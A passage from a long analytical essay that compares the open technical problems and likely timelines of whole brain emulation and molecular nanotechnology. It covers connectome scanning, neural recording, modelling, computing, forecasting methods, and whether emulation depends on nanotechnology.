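A brain model at one level of detail can work only if its builders can summarise everything below that level without changing how the modelled brain behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. It lets a programmer emulate an old computer chip by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so nobody can predict their large-scale flow without simulating the small scale too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that WBE is infeasible if brains have no suitable cut-off level.

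In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that WBE would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9, which include the states and locations of protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence because it recorded the guesses of a small group with an interest in the subject. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the required level as unresolved.

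Moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the processing power required by ten million. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate, a million dollars would buy enough of it 25 years later on one hardware trend and 45 years later on another. The scan would also have to change, because an electron microscope shows the shapes of neurons and synapses but very little of the chemistry that level 6 tracks. Someone would then have to measure how each quantity added to the model behaves in living cells.

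If levels 4 to 6 are enough, eight open problems remain:

| Head | Open problem | Closest demonstration | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Imaging | A fly's nervous system, 1 mm³ of human cortex | About 1.2 million such blocks |
| Scanning | Tracing | Fly neurons, with decades of human labour | Tracing that needs almost no correction |
| Scanning | Molecular labels | About 20 proteins in small mouse samples | Labels throughout a human brain |
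| Recording | Living activity | Slow recordings of about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain | Enough human data to fit and test a model |
| Model | Function from structure | Estimating a synapse's strength from its size | Settings for every neuron and synapse |
| Model | Neuromodulation | Sensors for a few of the chemicals | Rules for how hundreds of them act |
| Model | Plasticity | Simplified learning rules | Learning that lasts for days |
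| Computing | Memory and data transfer | A simplified human-scale model on 14,000 chips | The same with realistic neurons and learning |

### Scanning the structure

The worm map of 1986 took 15 years. John White and his colleagues printed their electron microscope images and followed each neuron from slice to slice with coloured pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. Faster microscopes and AI tracing account for most of the drop in cost.

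At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. A total of $1 billion would require a further 8,600-fold drop in price, to about one cent per neuron. For the hardest human cells, $100 may be too low. In mouse cortex, correcting the traced local branches of one large neuron takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. But about 69 billion of the human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small, so the average neuron could cost much less than a large cortical one.

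The largest finished map is of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a very thin layer. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year, and the finished map has 124 million synaptic connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. *Cell* published the results in September 2026, though the team had released the map in 2025. The map is the first of a fly in which an intact neck joins the brain to the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs.

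The male fly reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. FlyWire, an earlier project, published a map of 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain in October 2024. It needed about 33 years of proofreading, which is slightly less per neuron than the male fly took, although the two totals may not cover the same tasks. At the male fly's rate, a human brain would take 23 million years of work.

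Only automation could make that much work feasible. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PATHFINDER, a 2025 AI system that proposes many ways of joining the traced fragments, then uses a second model, which processes a larger region, to judge which results look like real neurons. It made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. With the same gain, the 40-hour mouse neuron would take about half an hour. That would be a huge advance for mouse research, but at that rate the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still take about 20 million working years. Proofreading a human brain would be feasible only if people had to check almost none of its neurons.

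Researchers have so far mapped the wiring of only small blocks of mouse brain. By September 2025, the largest densely reconstructed block was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, published that year by the MICrONS consortium. It holds about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of its axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output. Two teams were working towards blocks of up to 10 mm³, one in the hippocampus and one in a loop of regions that includes the cortex. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fly's map as the largest of any brain and the mouse work as ongoing.

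One of those teams, led by the Allen Institute, planned to use two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain within five years would take 40 to 50 such machines. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take well over 100,000. Storage looks more manageable. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. Existing compression can shrink such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, reducing the total to about 19 exabytes, which the largest data-centre operators could store.

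#### Adding the chemistry

Electron microscope images reveal little about which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a neuron has, and both affect how cells respond. Expansion microscopy is the main alternative. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells, moving its parts far enough apart for a light microscope to distinguish them. They also attach coloured labels to chosen proteins. In 2025 one team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and traced its neurons about as accurately as with electron microscopy. The labels also showed which synapses excite their targets and which inhibit them. Imaging a block of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took six and a half hours.

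Labels can help with tracing too. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, used viruses to make mouse neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Each combination works as a barcode that lets software match two fragments of one neuron across a gap. This made automatic tracing eight times more accurate. But the viruses have to reach almost every neuron while the brain is alive, and the best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches between 5% and 20% of brain cells. For a human emulation, the person being emulated would also have to accept this treatment before death.

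### Recording a living brain

Zanichelli and colleagues measure recording capacity by multiplying the number of neurons recorded at once by the number of useful samples per second, capped at 200. By this measure, capacity has grown roughly a hundredfold since 2008.

Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which researchers modify an animal's neurons to glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they are active. One team has recorded up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but measured them only twice a second. A spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the method blurs spikes together or misses them. Electrode probes detect single spikes, but usually from a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, which makes neurons glow more or less brightly as their voltage changes, may eventually detect single spikes in as many neurons as calcium imaging can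 record. So far it has recorded over 300 mouse neurons at 400 samples a second, and tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae for short periods.

The million-neuron recording therefore collected two million samples a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain at the limit of 200 samples a second per neuron would collect 14 billion. No method yet captures single spikes in more than 90% of the neurons of any animal. Researchers have come closest with slower recordings, which cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half the neurons in the worm.

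More money would not obviously close the gap in mammals. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out individual cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Researchers can spend years imaging a dead brain to map it, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping mammalian brains to become feasible long before recording every cell in them.

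Human recordings are even sparser, because the optical methods require genetic changes to the neurons. Surgeons can implant electrodes in patients who need them for medical reasons or who volunteer for trials. A common device has 96 channels. The neural tests in the WBE milestone would have to rely on samples like these, or on better implants. Even if the model matched the recordings well, nearly all of its neurons would remain unchecked.

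### From a map to a working model

Circuits with the same wiring diagram can behave differently. Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C. If a signal from either is enough, C fires whenever A or B is active. If C needs both signals, it fires only when A and B are active together. If B's synapse inhibits C, C may fire only when A is active and B is quiet. The diagram is the same in all three cases, so emulating a real brain would also require finding the thresholds and synapse strengths of billions of cells.

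Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years but still have no emulation of it. One reason is that the 1986 map combines data from five different worms. Later teams mapped single worms and found that as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may therefore not match any real worm.

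The map also leaves out some of the signals. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in living worms and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that spread to cells they share no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can work this way. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included them.

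Volunteers started OpenWorm, an attempt to simulate a whole worm, in 2011. Its model can crawl in a basic way, but in the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons send commands to the body and receive no sensory information back. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed many values from other species.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, is the best attempt so far at closing this loop between brain, body and surroundings. It has 136 detailed neurons, fewer than half the worm's total, and a soft simulated body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag path that a worm takes towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical measurements from real cells and set the others by grouping them with similar ones. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled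 recordings, but other synapse settings might fit equally well. The model covers only one kind of behaviour. Real worms also learn, mate and sleep, which it cannot yet reproduce.

#### Evidence that less detail may do

The best evidence for optimism comes from the fruit fly. The 2024 brain model that Eon later used has only one fitted number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. It is set so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produces about 80% of the maximum firing in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, including which neurons a fly needs for feeding and for cleaning its antennae.

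This suggests that wiring, plus a guess at which synapses excite and which inhibit, explains a lot about some short, reflex-like behaviours. The model is at level 4 but omits most of that level's details. Its builders tested it mainly on two well-studied circuits. Unlike neurons in a real brain, its neurons are silent unless stimulated, and it cannot learn. Philip Shiu, who led the work, also co-wrote the 2025 report that describes these results as encouraging.

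Since nobody can record every cell in a human brain, builders would have to infer most of the emulation's settings from the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules for this inference in small animals, where researchers can map the wiring, label the molecules and record the activity of the same individual, and then applying those rules to larger brains. One such rule is already known from slices of mouse cortex, where larger synapses are reliably stronger. Nobody knows whether rules from a fish or a fly would hold for human neurons, and even applying them to a mouse would be a severe test.

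#### Chemicals and learning

Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin can make the same wiring act differently when an animal is hungry, frightened or asleep. Researchers can now make neurons in living mice glow in response to several neuromodulators, but sensors exist for only a handful of the 500 to 850 peptides that chemists have identified in the mouse brain. Most brain models omit neuromodulation or treat it very crudely.

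Plasticity is essential for the WBE milestone because the emulation has to keep what it learns over several simulated days. One common modelling rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule reproduces the results of some experiments but not, for example, the effects of rapid bursts. Lasting changes also unfold over hours or days through chains of molecular reactions, which are hard to observe in living tissue.

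To test whether a scan captures memory, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an insect or a snail, scanning its brain, and seeing whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. They also warned that late funding would help unevenly, because money can buy more microscopes and computers fairly easily but does less to speed up neuroscience when nobody yet understands the problem.

### Computing power

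The El Capitan supercomputer can carry out about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and has 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, it is already fast enough to emulate a human brain at level 4, but has only about two-thirds of the memory needed. A level 5 emulation would run about 5,700 times slower than real time on it. The WBE milestone allows any speed, but one simulated day would take nearly 16 years, which would make the learning tests impractical.

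Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about simulating detailed neurons because they assume far fewer parts per cell. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, while the newer estimate uses five, which may be enough to capture how a neuron's branches process signals. On that assumption, a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 AI chips, would be roughly large enough to simulate a human brain. In 2024 one team ran a simplified human-scale model on 14,000 chips. These estimates exclude neuromodulation and lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation built to them would form no new memories and fail the milestone.

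The main limits are now memory and the connections between chips. A simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which one modern AI chip can perform. But the model also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and a chip such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so it has to be split across at least four to seven chips. These chips have to exchange spikes constantly, because neurons in one part of the brain connect to neurons in many others.

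This imbalance has been growing. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed of moving data to and from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing becomes about 240 times faster in ten years and the links about five times faster. Programmers can reduce the traffic by updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it, instead of thousands of times a second. This works better for simple neuron models than for detailed ones, in which voltages change continuously.

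Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing versions would need several hundred trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of what emulating the brain at level 4 needs.

### Could the whole approach fail?

Richard Jones, the physicist who doubted the moving parts in Drexler's factory, thinks that levels 4 to 6 are much too coarse. In a 2014 essay, *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he argued that computers separate logic from physics because engineers designed them that way, and that there is no reason to expect the same separation in brains, which evolved. A single protein molecule in a cell can act as a switch, changing shape when another molecule binds to it, so Jones regards the molecule, rather than the neuron, as the basic unit of computation in living things. On his view, a model that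 tracked only neurons and synapses would leave out much of the processing.

If he is right, no current method could meet the computing requirement. Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover billionths of a second, and a few microseconds at best, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Level 10 would need 10⁴³ operations a second.

The usual reply is that molecules may matter only through their combined effects. Thousands of them might together determine a synapse's strength, in which case a model could store the strength and ignore the molecules. The link between a synapse's size and its strength supports this, as does the success of the one-number fly model. Brains also work reliably despite noise at the molecular level, so they can't depend on the exact state of every molecule. But the evidence for this reply is much stronger for fast signalling than for memory.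 The fly model did not cover learning, and slow molecular changes seem most likely to matter for lasting memories.

A related worry is that chaos would make even a nearly perfect emulation drift away from the original brain. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences between two copies grow until they do quite different things. Experimenters have also found that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that the original brain would not repeat itself exactly either. They ask only that the emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that it behaves as the person might have. This seems a reasonable standard, and the WBE milestone follows it by testing for the person's memories and typical responses instead of an identical future.

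The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2022 that optimism about WBE may be misplaced even if minds are computations. In that case, a mind could in principle run on a computer, but engineers would still need to know which physical details carry the computation and whether anyone can read them from a scan. Supporters can fairly reply that these are questions for experiments, which are cheap to run on worms and flies, but the worm experiments so far have mostly revealed more things that a model needs.

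Other critics doubt that a brain can be emulated without its body. Hormones affect mood, and a person's motor skills are tuned to the size and strength of their limbs. Defenders point out that people lose limbs and receive new organs without losing their memories or personality. An emulation might need time to adjust to an unfamiliar body, which is a much smaller problem than the others on the list.

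### Ways round full reconstruction

Some researchers hope to learn what neurons do by experimenting on them, instead of inferring it from a complete map. David Dalrymple (davidad) tried this in Nemaload, a worm project that ran from 2011 to 2013. He planned to switch neurons on and off with light, watch the effects on the others and build a model from the results, but the tools were not yet good enough. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed a larger version, which would measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs and would take thousands of hours of experiments.

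A partial map could reduce the number of measurements such experiments need. A fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, too many to test one by one. Only about 0.01% of those pairs share a synapse, so researchers who tested only those would have about two million to measure. This approach depends on neurons that don't share a synapse having little direct effect on each other, and the worm results give some reason to doubt that.

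Researchers can also model neural activity without mapping the wiring. Eric Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to new films. A similar model for worms predicts activity about 20 seconds ahead. The results imply that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, 30 times as many as its builders had. Such models can be useful to neuroscientists, but they are simulations rather than emulations. A human version would also require far more recordings of living neurons than anyone knows how to make.

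## Comparing the two lists by counting problems

The simplest way to compare two lists of problems is to see which is longer. Dan Clemmensen did this in a reply to Csoka on 18 April 1998. He thought uploading needed much more computing power and major advances in neurophysiology. For nanotechnology, Drexler had already described the diamond machinery rigorously in *Nanosystems* and had sketched, less rigorously, how to reach it through wet chemistry. Clemmensen wrote that the number of problems on that path was "miniscule by comparison to uploading problems". Rapid research on carbon nanotubes seemed to offer an even simpler path. He therefore expected nanotechnology to come first, unless a superintelligence appeared and delivered both almost at once.

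A shorter list means an earlier arrival only if both lists are complete, the problems on them are about equally hard, and both divide the work equally finely. Clemmensen stated none of these premises, and all three are doubtful.

### What the count assumes

Supporters of each technology have since published lists of what it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom divided WBE into three main capabilities and 20 smaller ones. Freitas and Merkle maintain the Nanofactory Collaboration's list for MNT, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*. It has four main capabilities, 30 groups of problems and 100 separate items. Comparing the 100 items with the 20 smaller capabilities gives MNT five times as many problems as WBE, the reverse of what Clemmensen thought. But MNT has only one more main capability than WBE, and the lists of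 open problems in the last two sections have eight problems each.

The count depends on how finely people divide the work. A forecaster who splits a 20-year problem into two 10-year problems, to be solved one after the other, doubles the count, but the expected time is still 20 years. A single entry can also cover a lot of work. "Reliable reactions" is one of the eight open problems for MNT. In 2007, Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation that he and Merkle had defined 53 reaction sequences with 252 steps for building diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. They had typically found three possible side reactions or rearrangements for each reaction.

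The items also differ enormously in size. One entry on the Nanofactory Collaboration list is a literature review of how readily diamond surfaces turn to graphite. Another is developing control systems that could run a billion assembly stations in parallel. Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives one line each to removing noise from images and to a mathematical model of how the brain's parts behave, which would have to cover learning. One very hard problem can take longer than ten easy ones. If the ten take two years each, a single team could finish them in 20 years, while the hard one might take 50.

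The least plausible premise is that the lists are complete. Freitas and Merkle call their own list "lengthy but almost certainly incomplete", and say it is longest for mechanosynthesis because they worked on that first. Mechanosynthesis has 55 of the 100 items and massively parallel assembly has eight, even though running billions of tools at once is a substantial task. People find problems by working on a technology, so one that nobody has tried to build seems to have few. Clemmensen was comparing neuroscience, where generations of experimenters had found complications, with a field that had one main textbook and almost no experiments. Ten years later, in their letter on the Foresight Institute site, Freitas and Merkle still counted "zero years" of intense research on diamond nanomachinery.

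Freitas warned in the 2007 interview that working through the details reveals "all sorts of hidden roadblocks", and that many plausible-looking reactions fail on closer study. Such roadblocks seem to have made the work take longer than he expected. He estimated that $5 million over five years could achieve simple mechanosynthesis, including placing carbon on a diamond surface. Cowie and colleagues reported placing carbon 19 years later, on silicon. His estimate assumed steady funding, so 19 years is not a fair measure of the overrun. But even counting from 2017, when the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm that did the work, the result took nine years.

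The WBE list is incomplete too. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that there is no official list of the brain components an emulation must include, and the worm experiments keep adding candidates. Still, researchers have at least tried to scan, record and model small brains, so they have probably met more of the difficulties.

A count does carry some information when nobody knows how hard each problem is. Suppose each problem has a 5% chance of taking a century. A list of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one that does, and a list of 16 has a 56% chance. Clemmensen's argument would have some force if one person had studied both fields equally well and drawn up both lists in the same way.

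### Problems in series and in parallel

Even if both lists are complete and all the problems are equally hard, the shorter list can take longer to finish. Suppose, again for illustration, that each problem takes ten years on average and that the waiting times are exponential, meaning that researchers have the same chance of solving a problem in the coming year however long they have already worked on it.

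If a path has four such problems in series, meaning researchers must solve each one before starting the next, the average total is 4 × 10 = 40 years.

Now take a path with eight such problems in parallel, each with its own team. With eight teams at work, the first success comes after 10/8 years on average. Seven problems remain, so the next success takes another 10/7 years on average, and so on until one team is left, which needs another ten years. The average total is

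10 × (1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 27 years.

The sum in brackets, the eighth harmonic number, is about 2.72. The path with twice as many problems finishes 13 years sooner on average and finishes first about 71% of the time. Doubling the parallel list to 16 problems would add less than seven years, while doubling the serial list would add 40. A parallel path would need 31 problems before its average wait passed 40 years.

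Exponential waiting times are a crude model of research, because teams learn from failure and building thousands of microscopes takes a fairly predictable time. But the ranking does not depend on this assumption. If each took exactly ten years, the four problems in series would still take 40 years and the eight in parallel would take ten.

MNT looks closer to the serial case. Freitas and Merkle point out that mechanosynthesis has to work before anyone can make it massively parallel. Engineers also need reliable reactions before they can build solid parts, and parts before they can build a machine that copies itself. They can do some work at the same time, such as simulating bearings and motors.

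WBE looks closer to the parallel case. Sandberg and Bostrom found few capabilities that had to wait for another to be completed, and thought that work on many of them could proceed at once. They expected progress in one area to help others. For example, better microscopes make image-processing software more useful. They also warned that a slow area could hold others back by reducing demand and funding for their results. The eight-team example leaves out both effects because it treats the problems as independent.

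The last part of the WBE path is serial, however. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap goes from invertebrates to small mammals, then large mammals, then people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay sceptical of WBE's usefulness, gives a practical reason for working in stages. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule could not go back for it. The team would want to emulate at least one mouse first, and it would learn little from that test until the models were good enough to run.

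Problems can also be solved in parallel only if there are enough people to work on them. The 2026 essay estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation. Far fewer work on the direct route to MNT. The carbon paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors, all at one company. A group that small will have to do some tasks one after another, even if they could be done in parallel.

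### Fitting the pieces together

A list of parts can leave out the work of joining them. In the 1998 discussion, deluxe predicted that uploading would arrive suddenly, when somebody connected one incredible device to existing technology. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the WBE roadmap, answered with a story set in 2030. By then neuroscientists can simulate neurons accurately, useful pattern-recognition software exists, and an engineer has invented a process that takes solid matter apart while recording its structure. It seems that somebody "just has to combine" them, but the software is hard to scale up to the new scans, and the disassembler gums up on myelin, the fatty sheath around nerve fibres. When a human upload runs, it runs badly at first, because fine differences in serotonin receptors affect mental states in ways that researchers could not have learned from animal models. Sandberg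 thought the whole process might take several years once all the pieces existed.

Warrl kyree Tale'sedrin, another member of the list, thought the final step might be to combine five or six technologies that had each been readily available for more than a year. Sandberg accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that combining computers with phones to make internet telephony had been very easy, while combining computers with mechanics to make robots had been very hard. He thought it "nearly impossible to predict" whether a new combination would be easy or hard.

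Eon's virtual fly partly supports both men. The company assembled it largely from existing models, as Warrl would have expected, but much of the doubt about the result concerns the hand-set links between those models.

Sandberg and Bostrom leave integration out of their list of 20 capabilities. It appears only in their roadmap, as an automated pipeline that would turn a tissue sample into a running simulation with little human help. For MNT, Chris Phoenix suggested that engineers could scale up from self-copying assemblers to a full factory in months or even weeks, but Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation he was "very skeptical". A factory would have trillions of interacting units. Its designers would have to route materials, energy and waste through it, switch work between production lines when some failed, and find somewhere to send rejected parts. Nobody needs to solve these problems to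 build a single assembler. Each path therefore needs a period of integration at the end, and if Sandberg is right, its length is one of the hardest things to forecast.

### Multiplying many guesses

A long list can also make a technology look practically impossible. Suppose a forecaster gives every item a 95% chance of success this century and multiplies the chances together. She gets 36% for the 20 WBE capabilities and 0.6% for the 100 MNT items. WBE looks 60 times as likely as MNT only because Freitas and Merkle wrote a more detailed list.

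The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this way of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a low starting probability might still have been reasonable, and that the more likely mistake was assuming a candidate who had passed four stages would have only a 50% chance at each of the rest.

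Yudkowsky gave three reasons why such estimates come out too low. People forget to estimate the probability of each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, or they do not adjust it enough. They overlook other ways of reaching the goal. They also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so every added stage lowers the estimate. All three reasons apply to MNT. If engineers ever build working motors by mechanosynthesis, they will probably also have good simulations and plenty of funding, so a self-copying machine will be more likely than it looks today. They might also avoid some of the problems by taking the staged route through biology.

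Yudkowsky's worst example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman that cryonics was unlikely to work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine how a run of surprising successes should change the later estimates. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method because thinking through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating what a project will take. Companies routinely use the method, with fair success, to predict how many potential customers will buy.

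Commenters on a repost of Yudkowsky's piece raise similar objections. One quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another saw no evidence that the error is common and worried more about overconfidence. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct arithmetic, so the dispute is about how well people estimate them, and a few anecdotes cannot settle that. A forecaster can reduce the risk by using a few large steps instead of many small ones.

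She should also be careful when adding up alternatives. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses the reverse of the error Yudkowsky described, in which a long list of alternative routes makes an event look too likely. Five independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 67% chance that at least one works. But both routes to MNT end in stiff machinery with moving parts, so if nobody can make such parts work, both fail.

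### A better comparison

A better procedure is to divide both lists into items of similar size, each roughly a research programme with its own test of success. The forecaster then marks which items depend on others, gives each a range of years, and adds an allowance for unlisted problems.

The ranges should be wide, because estimates for a single item can change quickly. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years and billions of dollars. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and the AI tracing system PATHFINDER. For other items, nobody yet knows how much work they require. The 2026 essay treats the rules by which brains change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty for WBE. It estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change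 would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but its author does not know how many an emulation would need.

The table merges each path's open problems into five items and adds the allowance. All the ranges are invented to show how the method works.

| Path | Item | Timing | Illustrative years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNT | Reliable chemistry, with reusable tools and repair | From now | 5–15 |
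| MNT | Solid and moving parts | After the chemistry | 5–20 |
| MNT | A machine that copies itself | After the parts | 5–20 |
| MNT | A factory of such machines | After the first copy | 2–8 |
| MNT | Design and simulation | Alongside the others | 5–15 |
| MNT | Allowance for unlisted problems | Added to the total | 5–35 |
| WBE | Scanning at human scale | From now | 10–30 |
| WBE | Recording living brains | From now | 10–40 |
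| WBE | Turning scans into working models | From now | 10–50 |
| WBE | Computing | From now | 5–15 |
| WBE | Animal tests, then one human | After the other four | 5–15 |
| WBE | Allowance for unlisted problems | Added to the total | 5–25 |

MNT gets the larger allowance because nobody has yet made a moving part by mechanosynthesis. An average of 20 extra years may be too little, since Freitas said his own 16-year plan for a nanofactory could easily take twice as long.

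If every year within a range is equally likely and the items are independent, the four serial MNT items take 40 years on average, and the design work never delays them. For WBE, the slowest of the four parallel items takes 34 years on average, longer than the 30-year average for modelling alone because scanning or recording sometimes finishes last. The tests bring the WBE total to 44 years, so MNT is four years ahead before the allowances for unlisted problems. With those allowances, MNT takes 60 years and WBE 59, so the order on these figures depends on the unlisted problems.

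The timing column also shows where progress would matter. Saving a year on the chemistry would bring MNT forward by a year. Solving the whole computing problem tomorrow would bring WBE forward by less than a day on average, because computing is almost never the last item to finish. But if new experiments cut the upper limit for the modelling from 50 years to 30, WBE would arrive about six years sooner.

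## Checking whether one technology depends on the other

So far the comparison has treated MNT and WBE as separate projects. If nobody can emulate a brain without MNT, then MNT has to come first however long it takes, and the lengths of the two lists hardly matter. Anders Sandberg argued for such a dependence in a message on 18 April 1998. He thought uploading was unlikely to be feasible unless nanotechnology provided computing power, detailed knowledge of how the brain works, and a way of scanning it. He concluded that nanotechnology would almost certainly arrive "a long while before uploading becomes possible".

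This is a claim of hard dependency, meaning that WBE cannot arrive until MNT has. With a soft dependency, MNT would make WBE easier but would not be necessary. If any one of Sandberg's three claims is true in the hard sense, that alone is enough to determine which technology comes first.

### How the three claims have fared

The claim about computing has held up worst. The fastest supercomputer of 1998 carried out a little over a trillion operations a second. El Capitan, built from conventional chips, is more than a million times faster. That is fast enough for a level 4 emulation (one that tracks spikes and synapses).

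MNT might still matter if an emulation needs more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the price of ordinary computers to work out when a billion dollars would buy enough processing power to emulate a human brain in real time. They estimated 2022 to 2049 for level 5, which adds the currents inside each cell, and 2033 to 2068 for level 6, which adds small molecules. The 2022 date has passed, and the supercomputer El Capitan is still thousands of times too slow for level 5.

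Energy could be a bigger obstacle than price. At El Capitan's efficiency, a level 6 emulation in real time would draw about 170 terawatts, more than eight times the world's total energy use. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle 2018), a plan for reviving people preserved by the cryonics organisation Alcor, assumes molecular computers that perform 10²¹ operations per second per watt, which would run the same emulation on ten kilowatts. Nobody has built such a computer. Conventional chips will also improve, and the WBE milestone allows an emulation to run slower than real time, so even at level 6 the dependency may be soft.

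Sandberg's claim about neuroscience looks stronger, because researchers still lack much of the knowledge he had in mind. They have made progress without MNT, including a roughly hundredfold increase in recording capacity since 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's settings.

Merkle illustrates this problem with a logic gate that has three inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. Suppose an observer sees it fire when inputs 1 and 2 are on, but input 3 never happens to be on with just one of the others. She will conclude that the gate has only two inputs. To find her mistake, she has to switch on input 3 herself. Neuroscientists can already switch on neurons with light, as the worm experiments showed, but not throughout a human brain.

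Sandberg wrote that the only theoretically feasible scanning methods so far all involved nanosystems. Merkle had published one in 1994. It would divide the brain into 3.2 × 10¹⁵ cubes, each 0.4 microns wide, and molecular machines would take all the cubes apart over three years, recording the position of each atom.

But Merkle had already published a method that didn't need nanomachines in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), which he wrote at Xerox. He predicted that better microscopes, cheaper computers and automatic image analysis would make it possible to map all the connections in a human brain, and he thought this was "only a few decades away". He also suggested that a dozen or so stains might let researchers colour-code individual neurons, an idea close to the protein barcodes that E11 Bio now uses.

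By 2008 Sandberg had changed his mind. He and Bostrom judged that microscopes already had enough resolution for level 5 or anything coarser, and that the remaining work was mostly a matter of scale. In their sketch, 1,000 machines slice a human brain in three and a half years, and 1,000 electron microscopes with 1,000 beams each then image it in under four years. They expected a 1,000-beam microscope to be feasible within ten years, which was too hopeful, since the machines planned for the mouse brain have 91 beams. But adding beams takes money and engineering, not MNT, and expansion microscopy can now show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. The 2008 roadmap mentions MNT only as a source of "faster and alternative routes".

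Below level 5, better resolution would help little, because researchers would need to map proteins and perhaps their states. Taking the brain apart molecule by molecule would provide that information, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would require mature MNT, and that disassembly would probably be considerably harder than assembly.

### The dissenters of 1998

Clemmensen also thought many uploading methods relied on nanotechnology. He said anyone who expected uploading to come first would have to find "a non-nanotech solution" either for reading the brain's state or, in gradual uploading, for connecting the replacement parts.

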